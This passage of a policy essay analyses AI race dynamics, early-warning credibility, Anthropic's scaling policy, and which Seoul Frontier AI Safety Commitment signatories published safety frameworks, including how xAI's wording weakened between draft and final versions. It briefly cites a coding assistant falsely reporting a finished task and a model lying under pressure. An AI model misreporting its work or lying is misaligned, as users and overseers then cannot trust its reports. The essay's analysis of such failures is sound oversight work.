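In both of these models, each competitor chooses its safety level once. In a longer race, information about progress also lets developers check whether a rival has slowed down, so publicity can help even between close rivals.

In the Fudenberg and Koh model where each firm's work stays hidden until deployment, the length of that delay matters only at intermediate levels of risk, where firms can sustain joint restraint only if the delay is short enough. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

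More transparency does not always help, and a modest improvement in monitoring could make a race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, considers firms that suspect their rival might never stop. In one very dangerous example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If we read the model's unit of time as a year, the firms can still coordinate on stopping together when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news takes less than about seven months.

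There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback at the end.

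Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when behind, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. For example, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. Players could always see each other's choices, so the experiment does not show whether secrecy would have made them more careful. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, unlike a catastrophe that would hurt everyone.

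### Why a rival may ignore a true warning

Evidence of danger should make every developer more careful, since a catastrophe would hurt them all. But a developer also gains if its rival stops to do safety work, so the rival may suspect that a warning is a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines this problem using two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

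The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that something stays in its current state even after conditions have changed enough to justify leaving it. Because the labs are afraid of losing their place in the race, they set too high a threshold for the level of risk that would make them act. Even a compelling warning then fails to trigger joint action.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a safety project costs a lab 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the danger is real. Without a competitor, the lab would start the project once it put the chance of danger above 10 percent. If starting also meant losing 30 by falling behind a rival that kept racing, the lab would wait until it put the chance above 40 percent. If a warning led both labs to put the chance at 25 percent, they would both keep racing, although both would be better off if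 they started the project together. Each would start only if it expected the other to start too, as in the assurance game.

The second result is that disclosing the warning to get a rival to act can backfire if the lab selects evidence that makes the danger look more severe. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance of serious danger, and the lab always issues an alarming report when the danger is real. If the lab also issues one in 5 percent of harmless cases, an alarming report raises the rival's estimate to 83 percent. If the lab picks out its most frightening results, so that it issues an alarming report in 50 percent of harmless cases, the estimate rises only to 33 percent. A rival that acts only if its estimate exceeds 50 percent would then ignore the report even when the danger was real.

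According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. Suppose the rival in the example runs its own test, which detects a real danger 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 20 percent of the time. A positive result would raise its estimate of the probability of danger from 33 to 69 percent, enough to make it act. The prospect of such a test also discourages exaggeration, since the rival would soon discover it.

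This is a problem for the leading developer, which will often be the first to discover a danger. If checking the evidence takes an AI system of similar capability, competitors can't check it until they have nearly caught up, which is when public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. One possible solution is for outside evaluators to test the leader's system, provided that competitors trust them.

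Suspicion of this kind already exists. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that AI companies have spent years warning of extreme danger while building a growing business. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who think government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

Even a warning that everyone believes might not slow a race. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a limited disaster raises the players' estimates of the damage AI could do but leaves the pressure to deploy first almost unchanged. If each player thinks it would deploy more safely than its rival, the disaster can speed up the race, because each becomes more eager to stop the other from winning. The disaster slows the race only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as new liability rules.

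### What a safety document reveals

The effect of a safety document depends on which facts it contains. These race models concern information about capability levels. Test results can lead a rival to speed up if it learns that it is close behind, or show it that something it had thought impossible can be done. The same results can reassure a leader that it has time for more precautions. Publishing a released model's scores adds little to what rivals can learn by testing it themselves, but results from an unreleased model reveal much more. Capability results give an attacker only limited help, mainly by showing which model is worth trying to misuse or steal.

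Information about release timing is also more useful to rivals than to attackers. If a developer announces that a model will be three months late, a rival can use those months to overtake it. But a developer that wants others to slow down with it may have to share its release dates, because otherwise they can't tell that it has slowed down.

Publishing safeguard methods can make rivals more careful by reducing how much ground they lose when they take care. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teaching every team a technique that halved the ground it lost for each unit of safety would have the same effect as doubling µ. With public capabilities, the risk in the two-team example would fall from 42 to 23 percent. A rival that was waiting for a safeguard could also release its model sooner, with the safeguard in place. However, attackers can study a detailed description of a safeguard to find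 ways around it.

Details of a model's weaknesses are especially useful to attackers, but other developers also need them because their models may have the same weaknesses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that publishing exact prompts or reusable attack templates can make misuse easier. Publishing the prompts can also spoil the test, since developers might train their models on them. The benchmark therefore publishes overall results and gives the detailed evidence only to affected organizations and authorized reviewers.

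Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported a similar tiered system, in which trusted technical bodies see details that the public does not. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. Such warnings need not show competitors how far the developer has progressed, but they do nothing to make competitors more careful unless the government passes them on or acts on them.

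But restricting the details makes a public warning harder to believe, because a rival that sees only a summary cannot check whether the developer picked out its most alarming results. Giving affected competitors controlled access to the tests would help, as long as the tests did not reveal how to build a more capable model.

### Commercial secrecy as a reason for silence

AI companies have secrets to protect. A competitor that learned how a developer trained its model, or which data it used, might save a lot of time and money. Launch dates and results from unreleased models can also be commercially valuable. The Seoul commitments therefore make an exception for sensitive commercial information.

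But this is a weak reason to withhold a threshold. A competitor can read G42's threshold for help to biology novices, for example, without learning anything about the model's design, training data or computing budget. Nor would a competitor learn these things from a rule about who must approve a release and what evidence they need. A threshold might reveal sensitive information if it referred to a secret internal test or the size of a planned model, but the company could usually rewrite it in terms of the harm it wants to prevent.

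Competitors may still exploit the pauses that a threshold causes, but that disadvantage comes from being bound by a limit, and a company with no technical secrets would face it too. A company that withholds its decision rules to protect technical secrets should be able to explain what a competitor could build with them.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to letting outsiders check whether a company has followed its rules, because they may need to see unreleased models and internal records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes research on hardware that would let companies prove they are keeping commitments without exposing proprietary information. Until that hardware is ready, a company can give an evaluator confidential access and publish the evaluator's conclusions.

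Companies may also have legal reasons to say nothing. Participants in the risk-modeling workshop asked what would protect a developer that disclosed a danger before it had a fix, and suggested safe-harbor arrangements, which would shield it from some of the legal consequences. Without such protection, a developer might suppress information that would help others prepare. A safe harbor would remove this legal reason for silence, although competitors could still use the information.

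## Does publishing first lead other developers to follow?

So far, competition has mostly been a reason to stay silent, but some people in the industry think that a developer that publishes a demanding policy will lead its competitors to adopt the same standard, which they call a race to the top. Anthropic used the phrase in *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), where it hoped that once all frontier developers had such policies, they would compete to solve safety problems, because solving them would let a company go on to build more capable models. That hope assumes the other developers have already adopted a policy. It doesn't address whether one company's publication would lead them to adopt one, which is what matters to a developer deciding whether to go first.

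### Why competitors might follow

Writing a safety framework takes a lot of senior people's time, and the company that goes first spares the others some of it, because they can start from its finished text. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive said he spent 10 to 20 percent of three months on the company's safety policy and a co-founder spent half of the same period on it, which comes to about two months of work between them.

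A published policy also shows that a company can accept limits and stay in business. Anthropic told customers at the launch that the policy would not disrupt their use of Claude, its AI model. After that, rivals had a harder time arguing that such limits were unworkable.

Regulators may be the most important audience. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) observes that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require something companies already do. If they do require it, the first mover's competitors have to take on the same burden.

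Supporters also expect a careful company to attract staff and customers, and when one company publishes a policy, it becomes more noticeable that another hasn't. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer would hold back if the goodwill it earned by doing so were worth more than the 11 it gains by racing. But people would have to reward the restraint itself. If they reward companies merely for having a policy, each company can publish one and race anyway.

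### The first wave of frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks after Anthropic did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| September 26, 2023 | METR publishes a general guide to such policies |
| October 26, 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is developing a Preparedness Framework |
| October 27, 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the UK government's request |
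| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework as a beta version |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |

OpenAI published a similar policy three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind did so after eight. Both kept Anthropic's basic if-then structure but made changes. OpenAI (2023) avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without any increase in scale. It planned to track persuasion and cyberattacks as well as weapons and autonomy. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described Google DeepMind's approach as following "Responsible Capability Scaling", the UK government's term for this kind of policy.

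The safety buffer that Google DeepMind wanted suggests a more direct debt to Anthropic. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of six times the computing effort used in training, so that a model would not cross a threshold between one round of tests and the next. According to *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, an online critique, Google DeepMind wanted a buffer of at least the same size. By October 2024, Anthropic had found that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind may have borrowed a buffer that Anthropic did not yet know how to measure, or both companies may have taken the figure from the same outside advice.

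### Summits and shared advisers

Government pressure is another explanation for the timing. In September 2023, the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names the six that did so on October 27. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, starting with responsible capability scaling. OpenAI announced its framework in a document it wrote for the summit.

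Later frameworks also came out close to summits. Google DeepMind published its framework the week before the Seoul summit, where it planned to discuss it, as Semafor reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. Meta published in early February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic, and describes its framework as in line with the commitments it signed in Seoul. An online commentary from that week, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, predicted that several more companies would publish within days to meet a deadline at the next summit, in Paris. We wouldn't expect this clustering if companies had only been imitating Anthropic.

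The companies also had advisers in common. METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after Anthropic's policy came out. It said there that it had been consulting with several parties on such policies, and that it thought it realistic to hope more than one developer would have a reasonably strong one within a few months. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the idea and, in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also cited emerging government policy as an influence. OpenAI already had a joint board with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain capability level, starting with GPT-4. OpenAI might have written something similar even if Anthropic had published nothing.

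Going first may still have had an effect. The UK government noted in October 2023 that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into practice, and having a real example may have made its request harder to refuse. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and reports that many modeled theirs on Anthropic's. The evidence that Anthropic influenced what the other companies wrote is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they wrote frameworks because Anthropic had gone first is much weaker.

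### Anthropic's own assessment

When Anthropic replaced much of the policy in February 2026, it reviewed its original hopes for it (Anthropic, 2026). It had expected the policy to force its own staff to build safeguards in time and to encourage competitors to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real, and that governments would then help with safeguards too difficult for one company.

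Anthropic considers the effect on its own safeguards a success. To comply with the policy, it developed classifiers, AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It put these and stricter security into effect in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects. But he is unsure that the goal deserved so much effort, and worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights drew attention from more ordinary security work.

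Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks, and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union. Its judgment deserves less weight here because it could watch its own teams respond to the policy but could not observe why its competitors acted.

Anthropic concedes that the thresholds mostly failed to produce agreement about the risks. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, but this did not establish whether they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold has a weak case for asking others to act. Anthropic adds that governments have acted slowly and that policymakers have shifted their attention toward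 competitiveness and growth.

This failure matters for the race to the top because a rival will probably want to be convinced of the danger before it accepts a long delay, even though it can copy a threshold without being convinced.

### Copying the document or copying the cost

A company gives up little by describing its tests and thresholds, but it is more likely to lose ground to competitors if it promises what it will do when its safeguards are not ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the UK government's request, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its capabilities outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. Dragan and colleagues instead described a mitigation plan that would consider the overall balance of benefits and risks.

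A company can also promise drastic action at a threshold it does not expect to reach soon. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's first framework better than expected but vague in places, with "Critical" thresholds that seemed too high. The critique *Meta Frontier AI Framework* similarly argues that Meta could narrow the uses it proposed for a model and so never trigger its promise to stop development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no company had adopted all the strongest commitments that others in the industry had already made.

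The classifiers are a better test, because they are expensive to run well. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's engineers had to build them into the company's production systems and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same checks. A company is unlikely to do all this just to make its framework look complete.

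Some competitors seem to have followed. Anthropic publicly described its planned classifiers in October 2024, seven months before it activated them, hoping the plans would be useful to others. It now reports that some companies have implemented similar classifiers, but it doesn't say which companies or when. The precautionary safeguards of 2025 that Bengio and colleagues reported may be further examples.

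These safeguards suggest that imitating another developer's framework could be easy at first and demanding later. A developer might adopt thresholds in 2023 because a summit was approaching and the thresholds seemed far off. Two years later, its own model gets close to one, and it has to pay for safeguards or explain publicly why it won't. If this happened, the first wave of frameworks accomplished more than its critics expected. But the same companies might have added classifiers anyway once their tests looked worrying. We would need to know how they made those decisions to tell whether the frameworks made a difference.

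In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences," and the race started anyway. Anthropic had not published a limit, however, so this case provides little evidence of how rivals would respond to one.

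Companies could also promise to copy each other's safeguards. GovAI reports that Anthropic committed in its 2026 policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and Anthropic can match them at comparable cost. If every developer promised this, one that adopted an expensive safeguard could expect its rivals to take on the expense too, but it would have to publish enough detail to show them that the safeguard worked.

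### Customers and holdouts

Customers reward only the safety they can recognize, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, so competition is best at fixing problems that customers notice. If a coding assistant falsely reports that it has finished a task, its users will complain, and some will switch to a competitor that has fixed the problem. Users get no direct benefit from a classifier that stops a stranger from making a weapon, and they mainly notice it when it blocks a legitimate question, so their complaints can push a company toward weaker safeguards.

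Even if most developers follow a good example, one that does not can still cause a disaster. How much this matters depends on the type of risk. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 65 percent. If nine of them adopt safeguards that cut their own risk to 1 percent, the total falls to 18 percent. If the tenth does the same, it falls below 10 percent. Partial adoption is very valuable in this case, although the holdout accounts for about half of the remaining danger.

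Deliberate misuse is different because a terrorist can choose which model to use. Nine well-guarded models offer little protection if the tenth is just as capable and has no safeguards. If the tenth is a year behind the others, their safeguards delay the danger by about a year. Karnofsky thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, which suggests that setting an example will not be enough to persuade every company to follow.

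Many supporters of the race to the top accept that voluntary action may not be enough. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Amodei told the UK summit that company policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute.

### Ratings and reputation

Public ratings are meant to make lagging companies uncomfortable. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, scored six companies' October 2023 policies against 42 practices the UK government had recommended. The review was intended to encourage a race to the top. Scores ranged from 48 percent for Meta to 82 percent for Anthropic, the only one of the six that had published a scaling policy. Microsoft had only referred to the one OpenAI was still writing.

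The scores had little visible effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within seven months, but the documents the reviewers scored show that both were already working on them. Meta had the lowest score and took another 15 months. This doesn't prove that ratings are useless, because there were only six companies and no comparison group. In a stronger test, raters would publish some of the failures they found, send the rest to the companies privately, and check a year later whether the companies had fixed more of the public ones.

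There is a little more evidence that publishing affects the company that does it. Anthropic released a report on its new safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky says that since then, when staff have considered changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This is one insider's account, but it describes a specific way the prospect of public scrutiny can discourage a company from weakening its safeguards.

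Reputation is a less reliable incentive when developers are praised for a promise years before keeping it requires any sacrifice. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, asked how far the company had benefited from people's reactions to promises it later abandoned. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments as a result. This penalty might make other developers more careful about what they promise, but it could also make the next developer's promise less valuable, even if that developer intends to keep it.

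## What did the Seoul signatories promise, and what did they publish?

A developer afraid to commit first might still do so if its competitors commit at the same time. On May 21, 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit opened, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, called it a world first for so many leading AI companies to agree to "the same commitments on AI safety."

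The companies signed the same text, but each would choose its own thresholds. A strict company could keep its promise while its rivals set thresholds they would never reach. Signing together meant that no company had to promise first, but it didn't settle how much each would promise.

### What the companies agreed to do

The signatories mainly promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses on what the companies will do.

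Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of its models before releasing them and, "as appropriate," before and during training. Under clause II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It also has to explain how it chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds. The company should set the thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. In the definitions at the end, the companies accept that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

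Clause III covers how each company will choose and apply safeguards. Clause IV covers what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. The company may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme," the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

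Clause IV is therefore a pause commitment. It requires a company without adequate safeguards to shelve its model, however far ahead its competitors get. It is the only part of the text that could make a company fall behind.

The remaining clauses are about carrying out the first four. The companies promise to keep improving their methods (V), follow their own commitments and assign people and resources to them (VI), report publicly on how they are doing this (VII), and explain what part outsiders play, if any (VIII). They also affirm existing good practices, such as testing by outside experts, protecting unreleased model weights, and publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do.

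None of the clauses mentions competitors, so the text does not allow a signatory to release a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival already has. On paper, each of the sixteen signatories made a unilateral commitment, although several of the largest later added conditions about rivals to their own frameworks.

### Ways out of the promise

The text leaves companies other ways to avoid the commitments. The first is that the commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models." Read strictly, that covers only the few companies level with the leader at any given time, and a company six months behind could argue that none of its models count. The threshold also rises as the leaders advance, so a model at the frontier in May 2024 would be far below it by late 2026, though it could do as much harm as before.

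Because the science is still developing, the signatories' approaches to meeting the commitments also "may evolve," as long as they announce the changes and give their reasons. This lets a company replace a poor test with a better one, but it is unclear whether it also lets a company drop the promise not to develop or deploy. The provision covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII," and that promise is in paragraph IV. A company that dropped it and published its reasons could claim to have followed the text, while a critic could answer that the company had abandoned the commitment, not just changed its approach.

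Clause VII lets a company withhold details of how it is carrying out its commitments if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit." The company itself weighs that benefit against its interest in secrecy. The exception covers reports on implementation, but not the promise to publish a framework, which comes earlier in the text. Commercial secrecy can therefore explain why a framework leaves out details more easily than why a company has not published one.

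Finally, the commitments are voluntary, the text names no body to verify them, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. Even clause IV depends on the company's own assessment of the remaining risk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

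Some of this flexibility was sensible while the science of testing was so young, but it makes breaches of most of the promises very hard for an outsider to prove. The exception is the promise to publish a framework before the French summit, since anyone can check whether and when a company published one.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined on February 7, 2025, three days before the summit opened in Paris. They were NVIDIA and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China (MLex, 2025), and they brought the number of signatories to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories have published a framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives dates for several later versions of these frameworks. The table shows each company's record, with an asterisk for those that joined in 2025.

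| Signatory | Published a framework? | First published | Later versions or latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | September 2023 | Version 3.4, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google | Before Seoul | May 17, 2024 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Magic* | By the deadline | Between May 2024 and February 2025 | |
| Naver | By the deadline | Between May 2024 and February 2025 | |
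| Meta | By the deadline | Early February 2025 | Version 1.1, July 2025; version 2 by June 2026 |
| G42 | By the deadline | February 2025 | |
| Cohere | By the deadline | February 2025 | |
| Microsoft | By the deadline | February 2025 | |
| Amazon | By the deadline | February 2025 | |
| xAI | Draft by the deadline, final version after it | February 10, 2025 (draft) | Final version, August 2025; latest version, June 2026 |
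| NVIDIA* | Around the deadline or soon after | By March 2025 | |
| IBM | Partly | By December 2025 | Summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | Partly | By December 2025 | Framework for AI that runs on devices |
| Mistral | No | | Nothing by June 2026 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | No | | Nothing by June 2026 |
| Inflection | No | | Still missing in early 2026 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | | Still missing in early 2026 |
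| MiniMax* | No | | Still missing in early 2026 |
| 01.AI* | No | | Still missing in early 2026 |

Some of the 2025 dates are inferences. METR had counted twelve frameworks by March 2025, and its list appears to be in order of publication. G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon appear on the list after Meta, which published in early February, and before xAI, whose draft is dated February 10.

Twelve of the twenty signatories have therefore published a framework, two have published something narrower, and six have published nothing. METR's count was the same in December 2025 as in March. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI completed after February 2026, still lists the same six companies as having no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) confirms that Mistral and Zhipu still had none as of June 2026. Nearly all the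 progress came before the deadline or within a few weeks of it.

Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories give regulators a safety framework, so it may have one that only officials have seen. That would not satisfy the Seoul promise to publish one.

The Seoul commitments prompted at most eight of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed, and Magic seems to have done the same. Google is a borderline case, because it published only four days before the summit. The other eight companies published after signing, most of them in the last days before the deadline.

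The companies that published early have kept revising their policies. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026. Meta's second version has a new name, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. A company can therefore meet the deadline with one set of limits and operate under quite different ones a year later. The Seoul text allows this if the company explains the change.

### xAI's draft and final versions

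xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how a document can appear on time without committing the company to much. In its draft framework, xAI (2025) proposed rules for "future models not currently in development," which left out the models it was selling or building at the time. It planned to release an updated version within three months.

In the draft, xAI gave each test a placeholder threshold of "X%" with an example beside it, and said it intended to choose the real values later. The examples were fairly strict. One was a score of 15 percent on a test of practical virology skills, on which the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4 percent. xAI would have considered its safeguards adequate only if the model stayed within the threshold, so a model as capable as those would have had to refuse many questions it could answer.

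xAI missed its deadline of May 10, 2025, three months after the draft, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group cited in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). In July, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025).

SaferAI's researchers consider that release a broken commitment, because xAI's framework mentioned sharing test results. But the draft in force at the time only listed results among the things xAI "may publish," and Grok 4 could already have been in development when xAI wrote it. The release is harder to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which xAI had affirmed the practice of publicly reporting its models' capabilities and limitations. SaferAI also points out that Grok 4 scored above the draft's example thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

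xAI published the final version on August 20, 2025, more than six months after the Seoul deadline and more than three months after its own. It had dropped the example thresholds for hacking and for knowledge of biology. In their place, xAI (2025) adopted a limit on how often a model may answer dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It would deploy a system only while "maintaining an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries."

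This is one of the more specific clauses in any of the frameworks because it gives a number and ties a particular decision to it. But the questions come from xAI's internal test, so an outsider could not easily check the result. It is also unclear whether the number is low enough. If a model had a 5 percent chance of answering each rewording of a dangerous question, and the attempts were independent, a person would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts.

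A second numerical limit is much looser, and it shows that a precise threshold can still be a poor one, even though it is easier to check than a vague one. On a test of honesty under pressure, xAI requires the model to lie less than half the time, so a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass.

Elsewhere, xAI made its wording vaguer between the draft and the final version. The draft said xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. The final version says it may notify them if it decides that this is warranted. The draft also said xAI would temporarily shut down a system if it determined that leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, while the final version says "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system." Failing to act in those circumstances would have broken the promises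 in the draft, but the final wording allows it.

On December 31, 2025, xAI replaced this document with its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI (2026) is a revision of that framework, dated June 30.

### Did the frameworks contain what the companies had promised?

Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories. It announced on February 19 that ten had failed to fulfill at least one part of the commitment. The ten included Mistral, which had published nothing, and also Meta and xAI, even though each had published a document. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

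These grades are one advocacy group's judgment, made within days of several frameworks coming out. METR's December 2025 comparison is a simpler check because it records which elements each framework contains without grading them. Two of those elements, the thresholds in clause II and the promise to stop in clause IV, correspond to the core of the Seoul text.

Nine of the twelve frameworks, all except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, have capability thresholds. The Seoul promise covers halting both development and deployment, but METR finds that five companies set conditions for only one. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA have them only for halting development, and Cohere has neither. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have thresholds and both kinds of stopping condition.

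By this measure, six of the twenty signatories had put the main parts of the promise into a framework by the end of 2025. That result is better than it sounds, because the six include most of the companies with the strongest models. But METR counts an element as present even if the wording is weak. For example, it includes xAI among the nine companies with thresholds because of a sentence about thresholds that xAI "may utilize."

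### How thin are the frameworks?

SaferAI tried to measure the strength of the wording by scoring all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are too high, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible.

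A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. It got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 10 if it barely acknowledged it, 25 for a partial treatment with few details, and 50 for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The researchers combined the scores into a weighted average for each company.

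Overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33. The median is 18 percent, which on the study's scale puts a typical framework between barely acknowledging a subject and partially addressing it.

Low scores might only mean that the criteria are unrealistic, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. To test this, the researchers scored a composite framework that matched the best company on each criterion. For example, the composite gets 75 percent for having an executive in charge of risk because Anthropic scored 75 percent, while the median company scored 0. Overall, the composite scores 54 percent, three times the median.

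The composite shows that most companies could go much further without inventing anything new. It doesn't show that one company could manage every practice at once, because each company chose some of these commitments and left out others. The gap between the composite and the median company is largest for internal governance, where they score 75 and 20 percent. Much of internal governance is ordinary corporate practice, such as internal audits, which seven of the twelve frameworks don't mention. Even the composite scores only 39 percent for deciding which risks are too high, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to do this well.

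That last weakness is the most relevant to the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a company had breached its thresholds, and it is difficult to see how anyone could do that with thresholds defined this way. Most of the other criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. They never agreed to internal audits, for example, so a company with a low score there has a gap in its risk management but has not broken a promise.

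The scores have several limits:

- They measure documents, not behavior. A company with good private practices and a short framework scores badly, while one that ignores a detailed framework scores well.
- They reward having a process, however poorly designed. A company can score well for setting a threshold that is far too high.
- They depend on judgment, because the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressing a subject is not sharp. Several researchers reviewed the scores and published their reasons for all 780 of them, so a reader who disagrees can at least see why.
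- SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses, and G42 came third with 24 percent.

The study also covers the 2025 versions, so it does not reflect the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. Small differences between companies' scores mean little. SaferAI gives Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that scores companies' wider safety practices, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on explicit written commitments, in which Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail.

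### The Summer 2026 grades

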